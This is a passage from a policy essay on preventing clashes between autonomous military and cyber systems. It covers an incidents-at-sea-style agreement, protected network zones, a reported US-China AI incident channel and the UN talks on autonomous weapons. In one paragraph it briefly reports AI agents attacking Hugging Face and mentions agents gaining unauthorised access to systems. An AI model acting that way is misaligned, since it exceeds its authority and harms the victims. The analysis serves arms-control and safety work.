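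### An agreement on incidents, and zones to avoid

Horowitz and Scharre (2021), in *AI and International Stability*, proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, after a series of dangerous encounters between their navies. It required ships to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks and set out signals for crews to use. The two navies also met every year to discuss complaints.

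An agreement on uncrewed ships could require them to broadcast that nobody is on board, keep a fixed distance from other vessels and retreat if another ship comes too close. States would have some reason to comply even without a court to enforce it, because a ship that behaves predictably is less likely to provoke an attack. However, a captain who knew that an uncrewed ship would always retreat could push it out of disputed waters by approaching it. The agreement would therefore have to restrain crewed ships as well.

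Much of this would be easy to verify. Both navies could film an encounter, measure distances by radar and bring the evidence to the annual meeting. But the footage would not show whether software or a remote operator was steering, so the rules should cover every uncrewed ship. Applying the rules to hacking agents would be much harder, because the two sides may see different parts of an attack and neither wants to admit that its agent was there.

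Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that states agree not to send autonomous systems into certain areas. States could mark such areas at sea or in the air on ordinary charts, and use patrols and satellites to look for intruders. A ban on all uncrewed vehicles would again be easier to check than a ban on autonomous ones.

States could agree to keep their AI agents out of the computer networks of hospitals, power stations and nuclear command systems. Hospitals could mark their machines with a digital sign that agents would recognise. Nuclear commanders would be less willing to do this, since attackers could use the sign to find their systems. A victim might notice an intruder in a protected network but be unable to prove which state had sent it.

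### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Whatever rules governments adopt, they need a quick way to tell each other about accidents. The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

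Before the leaders' next meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, let the two sides share good ways of testing advanced models and establish a direct channel for warnings, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after a warning.

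Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. New American restrictions on technology exports had increased tension just before the meeting. As of late November, it was unclear whether the channel was working or whether the promised exchange had taken place.

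Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would need both countries first to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then to agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

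The July attack on Hugging Face shows why domestic reporting has to come first. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials would have had nothing useful to say for the nine days OpenAI took to trace the attack to its own agents. A low threshold for warnings would have helped, because there had been an alert in June.

A warning also has to be believable. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion from the United States is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If American officials would call it an accident in either case, their message gives Chinese officials no reason to change that estimate. Suppose the Americans then hand over logs that an innocent government could always produce but a guilty one could fake only one time in ten. The chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls from 50% to about 9%. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how it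 protects sensitive information, so the governments may need to agree in advance on which logs they can share without exposing military secrets.

The two governments could check that the hotline works by sending test messages every week and running joint exercises with invented incidents, recording how long each side takes to find an official who knows what happened. Neither could easily verify that the other had reported every real incident.

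### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Separate talks cover weapons that, once activated, choose and attack targets without further human approval. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. After more than ten years of discussion, a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an international instrument within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

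This is less than many states wanted. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

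The debate is mainly about protecting people from these weapons, but some of the proposed rules could also prevent clashes between the weapons themselves. A ban on unpredictable weapons would help each side anticipate how the other's weapons would react, and requiring human approval would slow an exchange of fire. Neither rule would necessarily apply to hacking agents.

Verification would be difficult because the same drone can fly under human control one day and choose its own targets the next. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always reveal how far people were involved in an attack. States could require each weapon to keep a sealed record of who approved its targets, and investigators could open that record after a suspected breach. However, the state that owned the weapon would usually hold the record and could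 refuse to hand it over.

The convention works by consensus, so a single state can still block a treaty in 2028. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), some observers and former military officers think states should be ready to consider negotiating outside it. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions that way. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty.
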